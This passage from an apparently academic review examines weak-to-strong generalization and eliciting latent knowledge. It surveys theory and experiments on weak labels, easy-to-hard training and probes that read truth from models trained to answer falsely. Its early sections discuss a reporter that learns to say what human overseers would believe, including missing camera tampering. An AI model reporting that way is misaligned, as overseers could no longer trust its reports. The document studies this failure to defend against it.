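The most direct reply is that a model may be initially biased towards the truth. Burns and colleagues cite John Wentworth's 2020 hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", concepts that are easier to elicit. If the correctness of a proof is such a concept and human opinion about proofs is more complicated, error-free labels on easy proofs may be enough to elicit it.

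The direct translator may be simpler than the human simulator, which gives this reply some support. The simulator needs a model of everything people infer and how they infer it, while the translator only needs to map each human concept to something in the predictor, such as which points in space contain a diamond. Developers might therefore favour the translator by penalizing complexity.

Christiano and colleagues answer that translation can become arbitrarily complicated while the human model stays the same size. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. Observers who see only the number of live cells in each large block could still recognize recurring objects and learn rules of thumb for how they move. The simulator needs only those rules of thumb. The translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, and its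 description grows in proportion to the size of the pattern, so the simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

The simulator may also add less complexity than it seems to, because a predictor trained on human data probably already contains a model of human judgement that the reporter could reuse. Christiano and colleagues do not depend on this argument, since the simulator can be simpler even without such reuse. But this possibility weakens the appeal to simplicity especially for language models, because they learn from human text.

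Some evidence supports the weaker claim that models still represent the truth when they answer falsely. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared. For example, the labels for Bob's addition problems marked a sum as right if its first digit was one too high. The study used 12 datasets and eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

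They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, using only prompts with Alice's name. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true item above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best kind of probe, trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, scored 0.79. For comparison, a probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one that had learned the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe thus still recovered most of the truth on the harder questions, closing 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, compared with 89% without the jump in difficulty.

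These results only partly support the natural-abstraction reply. The models' answers largely followed the errors they had learned for Bob, as the calculation would predict. The models still represented the truth internally, but they needed it to answer as Alice, and training only on flawed labels would do less to preserve that representation. In later layers, the probes sometimes tracked the model's output instead of the truth, so a developer also has to choose the right layer. Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer that is almost as informative as the best one.

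Burns and colleagues report a related result without this complication, since their students trained only on weak labels for the task. A probe trained on true labels averaged 72% on the original model's activations. After the model had trained on weak labels, the same kind of probe scored 78%, while training the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Weak supervision had made correct answers easier to recover from the model's activations, even though the student's own answers were less accurate than the probe's. Since the supervisor was a small model whose errors were hard to imitate, it is unclear whether human labels would have the same effect.

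### Whether simulating a human costs too much

Another reply is based on the amount of computation rather than simplicity. The human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the whole video, even to answer one question, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. A penalty on computation might therefore favour the translator even if its description is longer.

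Christiano and colleagues see more promise in this approach than in penalizing complexity, but still describe cases where it fails. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, finding the relevant ones may take more computation than simulating a person, particularly if the person needs little thought to answer the training questions. They conclude that the training set would have to include hard enough inferences, and leave open whether a clever choice of data could give the translator a lasting advantage.

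This requirement conflicts with the use of easy questions. If a mathematician can check a short proof in a minute, simulating the mathematician's check also takes little computation. To make the simulation take much more, the team would need proofs that demand long and difficult reasoning, but the labels are least reliable on those proofs. A penalty on computation may therefore work best when the questions are hard for people to judge but somebody still knows the right answers.

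Rewarding early answers can also produce a reporter that is neither a direct translator nor a full human simulator. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera and intends to steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet settled whether the theft will happen. A reporter can therefore answer sooner than an honest one if it stops as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that viewers will think so. Christiano and colleagues use this case to argue against a variant of the computation penalty that rewards reporters for relying on the predictor's earlier steps.

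### What a careful expert would say

The human simulator may also be less harmful than it sounds, because "what a human would say" depends on which human the model predicts and how much time that person has. A mathematician with ten minutes will miss gaps in a two-hundred-page proof. A careful expert with unlimited time could check every step, so a model that predicted this expert's verdict would be right about most long proofs while still predicting human opinion.

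Christiano and colleagues encountered this possibility while looking for labels that separate the truth from human judgement. They imagined a person who operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that people could discover. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, so concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator's label contradicts what the observer would say, so training on it favours the truth. The mathematicians could do the same by planting subtle errors in proofs and asking colleagues to find them.

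But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses would predict the operator's label too. Christiano and colleagues count this as a failure of the method, because such a reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics unknown to people, such as a property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. It is still a considerable improvement for the developer, because the reporter now fails only on what human concepts cannot capture, rather than on everything that an ordinary observer overlooks.

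How much this helps depends on the field. A long proof usually consists of steps that an expert can understand, so a careful expert's verdict may remain reliable for proofs far harder than those the team has the resources to check. It would be less reliable for a plan whose effects depend on undiscovered science. On this account, raising the difficulty might do little harm over a wide range and a great deal beyond it.

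This reply is less convincing when the labels are weak. A careful expert would not pass a flawed proof because its author is famous, so each such error counts 9 to 1 against the careful expert's verdict, just as it does against the truth, and pushes the student towards the verdict of the hurried mathematicians who wrote the labels. Clean labels on easy proofs avoid that push, but the careful expert and the hurried mathematicians would give the same answers on those proofs, so which verdict the student learns depends on its initial preference.

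## The case that the two are distinct effects resting on the same property of the data

The third position, from learning theory, is that correcting a supervisor's mistakes and answering questions that nobody labelled are different effects, but both depend on correctly labelled examples that resemble the ones the student must get right without help. If the training set has few such examples, both effects can fail, even in a student with no tendency to imitate people.

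### Correcting labels and going beyond them

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) separates two effects. In *pseudolabel correction*, the student is more accurate than the weak labels on the examples the supervisor labelled. In *coverage expansion*, the student does well on examples the supervisor left unlabelled. The mathematicians need both effects because they mislabel some short proofs and don't label any long ones.

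The theory relies on *neighbours*, examples that closely resemble each other, such as two wordings of the same proof. A student is *robust* on an example if it gives the same answer to all the example's neighbours. *Expansion* means that every sizeable group of examples in one set has many neighbours in another. For a group U in set B, let N(U) be all the neighbours of its members. B expands to set A, with constants c and q, if

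P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B) whenever P(U | B) > q

With c = 0.8, for example, a group that makes up 10% of B must have neighbours that make up more than 8% of A. Groups smaller than q are exempt. The condition also has to hold only for groups that would be judged correctly, or misjudged, by some rule the student could learn.

Suppose a robust student correctly judges a group of correctly labelled short proofs. It then gives the same verdict on their neighbours. If that verdict is also right for a neighbour with a wrong label, the student corrects the error by contradicting the label.

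If a robust student misjudges a group of long proofs, it also misjudges their short neighbours, many of which have correct labels. A student that fits its labels well can't misjudge many correctly labelled short proofs, so it can't misjudge many long proofs.

The bounds use the earlier notation: S(h, t) and L(h, t) are the student's error rates on short and long proofs, and S(h, w) is how often it departs from its labels. Let α be the share of labels that are wrong. For a student that is robust on every proof,

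S(h, t) ≤ S(h, w) + α(1 − 1.5c)

L(h, t) ≤ the larger of q and (S(h, w) − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

If c were 0, the first bound would be the label part of the additive bound. Expansion reduces the first bound, which can therefore fall below α, in which case the student beats its supervisor. If the student is not robust on a share ρ of the proofs in question, the first bound rises by 2αρ/(1 − 2α) and the second by ρ(1 + α/(1 − 2α)).

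Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, that a fully robust student departs from 10% of them, and that q is at most 3%:

| | c = 0.8 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible error on short proofs | 8% | 14% |
| Highest possible error on long proofs | 3% | 19% |

Weaker expansion raises both limits. (The 3% does not mean that long proofs are easier. The second bound uses an additional expansion condition, which makes it tighter.)

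Both bounds require a mostly robust student that fits its labels fairly well, and labels that are correct for more than half of the valid proofs and more than half of the flawed ones. Both also require expansion, but between different sets. Correction requires links between correctly labelled and mislabelled short proofs, while coverage requires links from long proofs to both groups. The constant c can differ between pairs of sets, so a training set may support one effect without the other.

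Lang and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment with film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that converts text into numerical representations. Neighbours were paraphrases, which other language models generated. The error rates for the student are the worst of five training runs:

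| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured c for correction | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Rule's error where it gave a label | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error where the rule gave no label | 16% | 29% |

On positive reviews, the student corrected nothing overall but still did much better than guessing on the unlabelled ones. This suggests that the effects are distinct, although a student that leans towards "negative", as the rule does, could partly produce this pattern. The values of c are also only estimates, because Lang and colleagues looked for the group with the weakest expansion by retraining the student on different samples, which may miss that group.

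Expansion depends on the student as well as the data. A student that only counts words could learn the labelling rule itself from the same reviews and labels, and would then copy every error and have to guess on the unlabelled reviews. The SentenceBERT student couldn't fit the rule exactly, which left room for it to improve on the rule.

### Where coverage expansion differs from easy-to-hard generalization

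Coverage expansion resembles easy-to-hard generalization in that the student must answer kinds of questions that are absent from its training set. But an unlabelled example is not necessarily hard; for instance, a review that contains neither "incredible" nor "horrible" may be easy to judge.

A hard example may also have no labelled neighbours. A three-page proof might resemble a two-page proof that skips a step, but a two-hundred-page proof resembles nothing the mathematicians have labelled. The second bound therefore covers a small increase in difficulty better than a large one, which fits Kordi and colleagues' finding that gains shrink as the difficulty gap grows.

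Pure easy-to-hard generalization also starts from correct labels, but the second bound allows for wrong ones, so it describes both handicaps at once. In this bound, their effects multiply. When 10% of labels are wrong and c is 0.8, each additional percentage point by which the student departs from its labels raises the limit on long proofs by 1.6 points. The increase is 3.1 points when c is 0.4, and 4.2 when 20% of labels are also wrong. As with the additive bound, actual losses may behave differently.

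### Examples with an easy and a hard pattern

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala) proposes a more specific account of which examples matter. Its measure, *overlap density*, is the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use.

A short proof by an advanced method could contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The mathematicians can check the proof line by line, so the easy pattern is enough for them to label it reliably. The hard pattern is the structure that makes much longer proofs by the same method valid, and the student can learn to recognize it from the labeled short proof.

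In a hypothetical set of 1,000 examples, the weak labels are 95% right where an easy pattern exists and 50% right elsewhere. The net signal for the hard pattern is the number of correct labels minus the number of wrong ones among the examples that contain it.

| Type of example | Number | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Net signal for the hard pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pattern only | 600 | 570 | 30 | 0 |
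| Both patterns | 100 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| Hard pattern only | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

The student can learn the hard pattern only from the 100 overlapping examples. Without them, it can neither correct the labels on the hard-only examples nor answer similar examples that have no label.

The same numbers give a prediction for the experiment that crosses weak labels with easy training questions. With true labels, every example that contains the hard pattern contributes a correct label:

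| Net signal for the hard pattern | All 1,000 examples | Without the 300 hard-only examples |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 400 | 100 |
| Weak labels | 90 | 90 |

Here the two handicaps overlap almost completely, because weak labels already make the hard-only examples useless and leaving them out does no further harm. Leaving them out may even help, since 300 random labels rarely split evenly, and a typical imbalance of about 17 would add noise to the signal of 90. But accuracy need not be proportional to these numbers. If a net signal of 50 is enough to learn the pattern, the student does well in all four conditions.

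The prediction also depends on which questions count as easy. If the team keeps every proof that the mathematicians can label reliably, the overlapping examples stay in the training set. If it keeps only proofs by elementary methods, it may be left with just the 600 easy-only examples, which give a signal of 0 even with true labels.

Shin and colleagues give the clearest mathematical statement of the third position by adapting Lang and colleagues' bounds to this setting. Correction requires groups of correctly labelled overlapping examples to have neighbours among the mislabelled hard-only ones. Coverage requires groups of unlabelled hard-only examples to have neighbours among the correctly labelled overlapping ones. The two conditions run in opposite directions, but both need the same link between overlapping and hard-only examples.

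To test the idea, Shin and colleagues estimated which examples contain which patterns. They classified an example as hard-only if the weak model had low confidence in its answer. They classified a remaining example as overlapping if its internal representation was among the most similar to those of the hard-only examples. They then trained student models on datasets in which the estimated share of overlapping examples ranged from 0% to 100%. On 19 language datasets, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model supervised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On nine other datasets, the weak labels came from a combination of crude rules.

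The student's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlapping examples. On some datasets the student performed almost as well as one trained on true labels, but on others it barely matched its supervisor or did worse. Shin and colleagues attribute the poor results to too few overlapping examples or to errors in identifying them. In a simulation where they controlled the patterns directly, most of the improvement was on hard-only examples, as the theory predicts.

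The results on real data may have a simpler explanation. Overlapping examples replaced others, including those on which the weak model had low confidence, so the labels probably became more accurate as the overlap rose. Moderately difficult questions with good labels might also be useful whether or not they contain two separate patterns. The language-model experiments measured gains from weak labels, not accuracy on kinds of questions left out of training, so they support only half of the claim that overlap drives both effects.

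### Concepts the student already has

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) assume that before training, the strong student model has a set of concepts, or ways of answering, and mixes them in certain proportions. Aligning the model changes only the proportions. The weak supervisor uses the right proportions but carries out each concept imperfectly. Nobody directly observes which concept produced an answer.

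Suppose a model scores proofs from 0 to 100. On one type of proof, its "careful referee" concept gives 80 and its "lenient reader" concept gives 40. The untrained model averages the two and answers 60. The team wants the careful referee's 80, and the supervisor tries to match it but gives 70.

Somerstep and colleagues model weak training as a compromise between the supervisor's labels and the model's original answers. In the example, the result is somewhere between 60 and 70. More data removes random variation but doesn't move the result towards the right answer, 80, so statisticians would call the method *inconsistent*. The two biases could cancel only if the labels and the original answers lay on opposite sides of 80.

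In a second method, *label refinement*, the model sees the weak labels and tries to produce better ones. This can help it infer which concept the supervisor had in mind. But if the model still gives the lenient reader a weight of 10%, it answers 76, so refinement is generally inconsistent too.

These results don't contradict those of Lang and colleagues, who ask only whether the student can beat its supervisor, while Somerstep and colleagues ask whether it reaches the target. A student that scores the proof at 76 beats its supervisor but doesn't reach the target.

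They also describe an idealized method that does reach the target. It identifies the concepts in the strong model's own answers and in the weak labels. It then matches each weak concept to the closest strong one and combines the strong model's version of each concept with the supervisor's proportions. Since 70 is closer to 80 than to 40, the method selects the careful referee and answers 80.

Somerstep and colleagues tried a simple version in which GPT-4o mini had to adopt a persona. They sorted the model's answers into clusters, picked the cluster closest to the weak models' answers and trained the model on that cluster. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas weak training reduced accuracy and refinement transferred the persona only partly. But a persona is easy to recognize in text, and Somerstep and colleagues say the method may be impractical for tasks such as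 mathematical reasoning.

The framework assumes that the questions stay the same, so it doesn't directly address a shift in difficulty. But it suggests how training on easy questions could be enough. If the student can already judge long proofs as a careful referee would, training only has to select that concept. Short proofs can do this if the careful referee and the lenient reader score them differently.

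### If a human simulator also fits

All three accounts are most informative about students that have the right concept available and are trained on data that favour it. But a human simulator may fit the labels at least as well as the right concept does.

In the conference version of their paper, Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion condition for correction fails if the student can reproduce the weak labels exactly and this copying rule is robust on enough correctly labelled examples. If the rule isn't robust on enough of them, it fails the bound's robustness requirement. Either way, the theorem offers no guarantee for a student that copies its supervisor.

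The effect on the mathematicians' labels depends on the type of error. If they accept flawed proofs because the author is famous, we can count the same proof under another name as a neighbour. A simulator changes its verdict with the name, so it isn't robust, and training the student to give consistent verdicts would discourage it from simulating the mathematicians. But if they overlook a subtle gap however the proof is worded, all the rewordings have the same wrong label. The simulator is then perfectly robust, and the mislabelled proofs have no correctly labelled neighbours to correct them.

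Clean labels on short proofs lead to a similar problem. If the long proofs that a simulator misjudges have no short neighbours, the simulator can be robust and still fit every label, so the coverage condition fails here too. In both cases, the simulator's mistakes have no correctly labelled neighbours. The theorems then don't rule out a simulator, and the student's initial preference matters again.

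The overlap account depends on whether the student can predict the supervisor's errors. In the worked example, 185 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. If all these errors are systematic, a student that perfectly simulates the supervisor matches all 1,000 labels, while one that always answers correctly matches only 815. The net signal of 90 shows only that the hard pattern fits the labels better than guessing does, which leaves open whether it fits them better than simulating the supervisor.

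Systematic errors can even reverse the signal. If only 30% of the hard-only labels are right, 90 are correct and 210 are wrong, for a net signal of −120. Adding the 90 from the overlapping examples gives −30, so a model trained on these labels learns the opposite of the hard pattern. Shin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the supervisor is wrong at most half the time on hard-only examples.

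Even perfect labels on the overlapping examples don't determine what the student learns, because it could fit them with the easy pattern alone or by predicting the human verdict. An experiment could add overlapping examples and measure both kinds of generalization. If missing overlap is the problem, both should improve. If the student tends strongly to learn the human verdict, neither should improve much on examples where people are wrong.

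In the latent-concept account, suppose the strong model also has a concept of what the mathematicians would say, which scores the proof at 72. The weak label of 70 is closer to 72 than to the careful referee's 80. This violates the assumption that each weak concept lies closest to its proper counterpart, so the idealized method selects the mathematicians' verdict, and more data only makes that choice more certain.

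## Experiments that combine weak labels with easy training questions

The mathematicians could label only short proofs, make some mistakes, and hope that the model copes with long ones. Or they could also label long proofs after a quick read and accept that many of those labels will be wrong. Researchers have run experiments of both kinds, but only the first kind combines wrong labels with a lack of hard training questions.

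### Where the difficulty gap lies

If the supervisor labels only easy questions, the student's test questions are harder than its training questions. The student then has to overcome both wrong labels and a lack of hard training questions. The bottom right cell of the two-by-two table covers this case.

If the supervisor labels hard questions, the student trains on the same kind of question that it will be tested on. The gap in difficulty is then between the questions the supervisor learned from and the ones it labels, so difficulty harms the student by causing label errors. This experiment belongs in the bottom left cell because those errors are the student's only disadvantage.

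In this second kind of experiment, the two failures will tend to occur together even if nothing inside the student connects them, because harder questions lead to worse labels, which lead to a worse student. Seeing both failures grow with difficulty is therefore not enough to conclude that a wrong concept of correctness caused them.

More simply, developers could train the strong model directly on the easy, correctly labeled questions that they would otherwise use to train the weak supervisor. They would then rely on the strong model to generalize from easy to hard questions, rather than relying on the weak model to do so and the strong model to correct its errors. Using a weak supervisor is worthwhile only if the strong model gains more from seeing hard questions than it loses from the weak model's labeling errors.

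### Supervisors that label harder questions than they learned

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, took the detour and tried to improve the supervisors. Their method adapts AdaBoost, an older technique that trains a series of classifiers, each of which concentrates on the errors of the ones before it:

1. A small language model trains on easy questions with true answers.
2. The method gives more weight to the tokens (words or parts of words) that this model predicts wrongly, and another small model trains on a sample drawn with those weights. This step repeats several times.
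3. The small models answer the hard questions together, voting on each token.
4. The strong student trains on these answers.

A small model's vote depends on its weighted error ε and on the error ε₀ that the small model made before any training on the task:

vote = log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(ε₀/(1 − ε₀))

A model's vote is positive only if its error ε is smaller than ε₀. If ε₀ is 60%, a model with an error of 50% gets a vote of 0.41 and one with an error of 40% gets 0.81. The error is measured on the easy training questions, so a model that does well on those and badly on hard ones still gets a large vote. Voting also can't remove a mistake that all the small models make on hard questions.

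Agrawal and colleagues report gains on hard questions from the same dataset of up to 4.34% for the combined supervisors and up to 2.42% for the students. On hard questions from a different dataset, the largest gains were 6% and 2.28%, respectively. Better supervisors therefore helped the students even though the supervisors had to generalize from easy questions to hard ones. These figures do not measure how much the difficulty gap reduced accuracy. PGR in this design is measured from the small models' accuracy on hard questions to that of a strong model with true labels for hard questions, so its zero point already includes the supervisors' own loss from difficulty.

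Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, measured how PGR changes when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data. The shift was not one of difficulty in the usual sense. In their opening experiment, AlexNet had learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs with one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur or altered brightness. The student, a classifier on top of a DINO vision model, trained on these labels and took its test on images with the same corruption. Some of the results were:

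| Images | Supervisor's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 56% | 64% | 0.74 |
| Brightness | 43% | 59% | 0.40 |
| Elastic distortion | 40% | 53% | 0.20 |
| JPEG compression | 38% | 53% | 0.10 |
| Contrast | 9% | 52% | 0.03 |
| Glass blur | 11% | 31% | −0.09 |

The shift lowered both the supervisor's accuracy and the share of the remaining gap that the student recovered. The student finished about 2 points below its ceiling with ordinary photographs, but almost 10 points below with altered brightness.

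AlexNet was nearly as accurate on elastic distortion as on altered brightness, yet the student recovered only half as much of the gap, so label accuracy does not explain all of this. The kind of error probably matters too. A particular distortion might make AlexNet repeatedly choose the same wrong classes, and a student can learn such a pattern.

Averaged over two versions of the experiment, the student did worse than its supervisor in 11 of the 19 cases. PGR was negative for 6 corruptions with the original AlexNet and for 14 when Jeon and colleagues retrained its last layer. Many of these values are close to zero, so it is safer to say that students usually gained almost nothing under severe corruption than that they usually did worse than their supervisors.

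Natural shifts gave similar results for images. AlexNet labelled wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from a new hospital and satellite images from a different period. Its accuracy on the three tasks was 43.8%, 66.9% and 26.2%. Students trained on its labels reached 46.8%, 67.8% and 25.7%, with ceilings of 95%, 98% and 60%.

Language models were less fragile. When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters labelled product reviews for one with 8 billion, PGR was 0.31 for familiar reviewers and 0.11 for new ones. For a pair of Qwen models, it was 0.53 and 0.30. In a third test, the supervisor learned which chatbot replies people found more helpful and then labelled which were less harmful. PGR was 0.22, compared with 0.23 when the supervisor had learned about harmlessness instead. On average, no plain student did worse than its supervisor in these tests. But students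 had more training examples in the shifted conditions, three times as many in the third test, so the comparison probably understates the harm from the shift.

The size of the loss also depends on the kind of shift. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found that, in gene-expression data, predictors trained on indirect labels partly transferred between cell lines but did not transfer over time.

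Jeon and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the student learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The student starts by weighting them equally and gradually favours those whose answers best match its own predictions. On the three natural image shifts, average PGR rose from 0.10 with equal weights to 0.16. Their explanation of why this works assumes that the supervisors' combined answer is already close to the best supervisor's. If most supervisors shared a mistake, the student would first learn that mistake and then favour the supervisors that made it.

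### Clean easy labels against noisy hard ones

Hase and colleagues directly compared labelling easy questions well with labelling hard questions badly. With true labels, training on easy questions usually provided between 70% and 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones, a share they call the supervision gap recovered (SGR).

Those percentages are less precise than they look. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and example questions in the prompt, the results on hard test questions were:

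| Questions | SGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| School science, by grade | 96% | ± 10 points |
| College science | 97% | ± 59 points |
| School mathematics, by number of steps | 79% | ± 60 points |
| Trivia that combines several facts | 72% | ± 93 points |

The intervals are wide partly because SGR divides by the benefit of training, which was often small. For example, on a mixture of high-school and college science questions, ten random examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 48% to 57%. The trivia data are too imprecise to show whether easy examples are useless or better than hard ones. The estimate is precise for only one of the four cases, school science.

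When Hase and colleagues added random label errors, high-school questions became the better training set once 10% of their labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong. They chose this two-to-one ratio partly based on human accuracy. Experts score an estimated 90% on the broad test from which these questions come, but at most 72% on difficult graduate-level science questions, so an error rate of 20% or more is realistic for the hardest questions people can label. In a separate test, they assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. With the same budget, training on easy questions gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not.

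These results suggest that using a weak supervisor has little advantage when the gap in difficulty is moderate. If training on easy questions with true labels already gives the strong model most of the benefit, adding hard questions with unreliable labels will help little. A larger gap leaves more room for improvement, but the weak supervisor also has to generalize across it, so its labels will be worse.

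However, the errors in this experiment were random, and a student can average out random errors. A supervisor that consistently misjudges one type of hard question would do more damage at the same error rate, so training on easy questions could become better than training on hard ones at an error rate well below 20%. The mathematicians also mislabel some of the short proofs, so they have no clean set of labels to use instead.

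### Filtering by confidence

A developer who has weak labels for questions of every difficulty can keep only the labels that are probably right. This leaves fewer wrong labels, but the remaining questions tend to be easier, so the model has to generalize from them to harder ones. The filter that Burns and colleagues tried stopped helping once the weak labels were 70% to 80% accurate. One would expect this from the trade-off, because a filter has fewer errors to remove when the labels are already good.

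*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured both sides of the trade-off. The supervisors were chat models from the DeepSeek and Llama 3 families with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the students had 67 or 70 billion. Each supervisor wrote ten solutions to each mathematics problem. Its label was the most common answer, and its confidence was the share of the ten solutions that reached that answer.

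As the required confidence rose, the labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. The mix of topics also changed, with counting and probability falling from 10.8% of the problems to 4.3%.

A moderate filter helped a great deal. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama student scored 75.2% with all the weak labels and 80.3% with a threshold of 70%. The ceiling was 80.4%, so PGR rose from 0.07 to 0.99. Stricter filters eventually made the students worse. The DeepSeek results on competition problems show this most clearly:

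| Minimum confidence | 500 test problems | 5,000 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | not reported |
| 30% | 21.2% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 17.6% | 16.8% |

Sampling error is a little under 2 points for the smaller test and about half a point for the larger one, so the 3-point drop on the larger test is unlikely to be due to chance. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of difficult and varied problems. In terms of the expansion theory, the filter helps the student correct wrong labels but makes it harder to go beyond the labels. But a stricter filter also leaves fewer training problems, which alone could lower accuracy. Training on a set of the same size with the original mix of difficulty would separate the two explanations.

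A similar filter made almost no difference in the image experiments of Jeon and colleagues. It kept only the images that three supervisors labelled identically. Students trained on those images averaged 50.1% accuracy over the three natural shifts, compared with 49.8% for students trained on all the images. Both were far below the ceiling. Agreement may be a poor guide to correct labels here because the three supervisors were copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting point, so they probably shared many mistakes.

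Confidence filters generally remove errors that the supervisor is unsure about. If the mathematicians always accept proofs by famous authors, they will do so confidently, and those labels will pass any threshold. The filter may even raise the proportion of systematic errors among the remaining mistakes.

### Relabelling the hard questions

Developers can look for better labels for hard questions instead of discarding them. Shi and colleagues did this in a second stage. The student from the first stage answered the discarded questions, and the same kind of filter removed its low-confidence answers. They then trained a fresh copy of the strong model on both the old and new labels.

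For the Llama student on GSM8K, they compared this with adding every new answer, confident or not:

| First filter | After first stage | Confident new answers added | All new answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.0% | 80.9% | 78.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| 70% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| 80% | 80.1% | 80.7% | 79.6% |

Adding hard problems always helped when their labels were fairly reliable and never helped when the labels were unfiltered. The differences are small given a sampling error of about 1 point per score, but they have the same direction at every threshold. The second stage also recovered much of the accuracy lost to an over-strict filter. On the 5,000 competition problems, the DeepSeek student's score rose from 16.8% after the 50% filter to 20.5% after a second stage with a 40% threshold.

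The second stage adds harder questions but no new information about what counts as correct, because the student itself produces the new labels. Their quality depends on how well the student generalized from the easier problems that passed the first filter. If it learned the wrong standard of correctness from those problems, it will confidently label the harder ones by that standard.

The form of the labels also mattered in these experiments. When the supervisor gave only final answers, the student scored 13.6% on GSM8K and the supervisor 14.6%. Shi and colleagues think that written steps let the student check a solution and learn from its sound parts even when the final answer is wrong. Findings about weak labels for yes-or-no questions may therefore not apply to worked solutions.

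In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) replaced some weak labels with the strong model's own answers. They added an output to the strong model, Qwen-14B, that estimates the probability that it can answer a question correctly. They trained this output by comparing the model's answers to school science questions from the ARC dataset with the true answers. On a new task, the model trained on its own answer if this probability was above 80%. Otherwise it trained on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

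With a Qwen model of 1.8 billion parameters as the supervisor, PGR rose from 0.45 to 0.71 on science questions, from 0.18 to 0.41 on yes-or-no reading questions and from 0.21 to 0.45 on questions about everyday situations. Each gain was about 2.5 points of accuracy. Choosing between labels accounted for only part of these gains. When Lang, Huang and Li trained the extra output but did not use it to select labels, the student still gained 1.9, 1.7 and 0.9 points. The true ARC labels apparently helped the student even without label selection, which fits the earlier suggestion that developers might give easy questions with true labels directly to the strong model.

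Selection needs an estimate of what the model knows that holds up on new and harder questions. Lang, Huang and Li scored the estimate by the probability that it ranks a question the model answers correctly above one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 50%:

| Test questions | Estimator trained on the same task | Estimator trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 92% | 89% |
| Everyday situations (CosmosQA) | 88% | 80% |
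| Yes-or-no reading (BoolQ) | 85% | 79% |
| Ambiguous pronouns (Winogrande) | 73% | 64% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 69% | 48% |

The last two tasks were much harder for Qwen-14B than ARC was. On school mathematics, the ARC-trained estimator did no better than guessing. Lang, Huang and Li still describe its generalization as decent, which is fair for the other tasks. Moving from science questions to word problems changes both the subject and the difficulty, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

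This result may matter more than the gains in PGR for plans that rely on both kinds of generalization. The method remedies weak labels only if the model's judgement of its own knowledge generalizes from easy questions to hard ones. If that judgement doesn't generalize, the student will keep wrong answers of its own and accept wrong labels from its supervisor. A shift to harder questions can therefore disable the remedy, even without a shared concept of correctness. The position that the risks are separate doesn't account for this, because it assumed that a remedy for one leaves the other in place.

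### What three conditions can show about the interaction

These studies fill the cells of the two-by-two table as follows. "Full" means that the student's training questions include the hard ones:

| Study | True labels, full | True labels, easy | Weak labels, full | Weak labels, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Random errors | Random errors |
| Agrawal and colleagues (PGR comparison) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
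| Jeon and colleagues (image tasks) | Yes | No | Yes | Images on which supervisors agree |
| Shi and colleagues (main comparison) | Yes | No | Yes | Problems with confident labels |
| Lang, Huang and Li | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The noise experiment by Hase and colleagues comes closest to covering all four combinations of easy or hard training questions with true or noisy labels. Because they varied the error rate, one can in principle compare easy and hard questions at the same rate, such as 10%, and with true labels. That would show how question difficulty interacts with random label errors, but not with the systematic errors that a human or model supervisor makes.

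Three cells are enough to put a lower bound on the interaction if dropping hard questions never helps a student with true labels. The interaction is the change in accuracy from dropping hard questions when the labels are weak, minus the same change when the labels are true. Under this assumption, the second change is zero or negative, so the interaction is at least as large as the first change.

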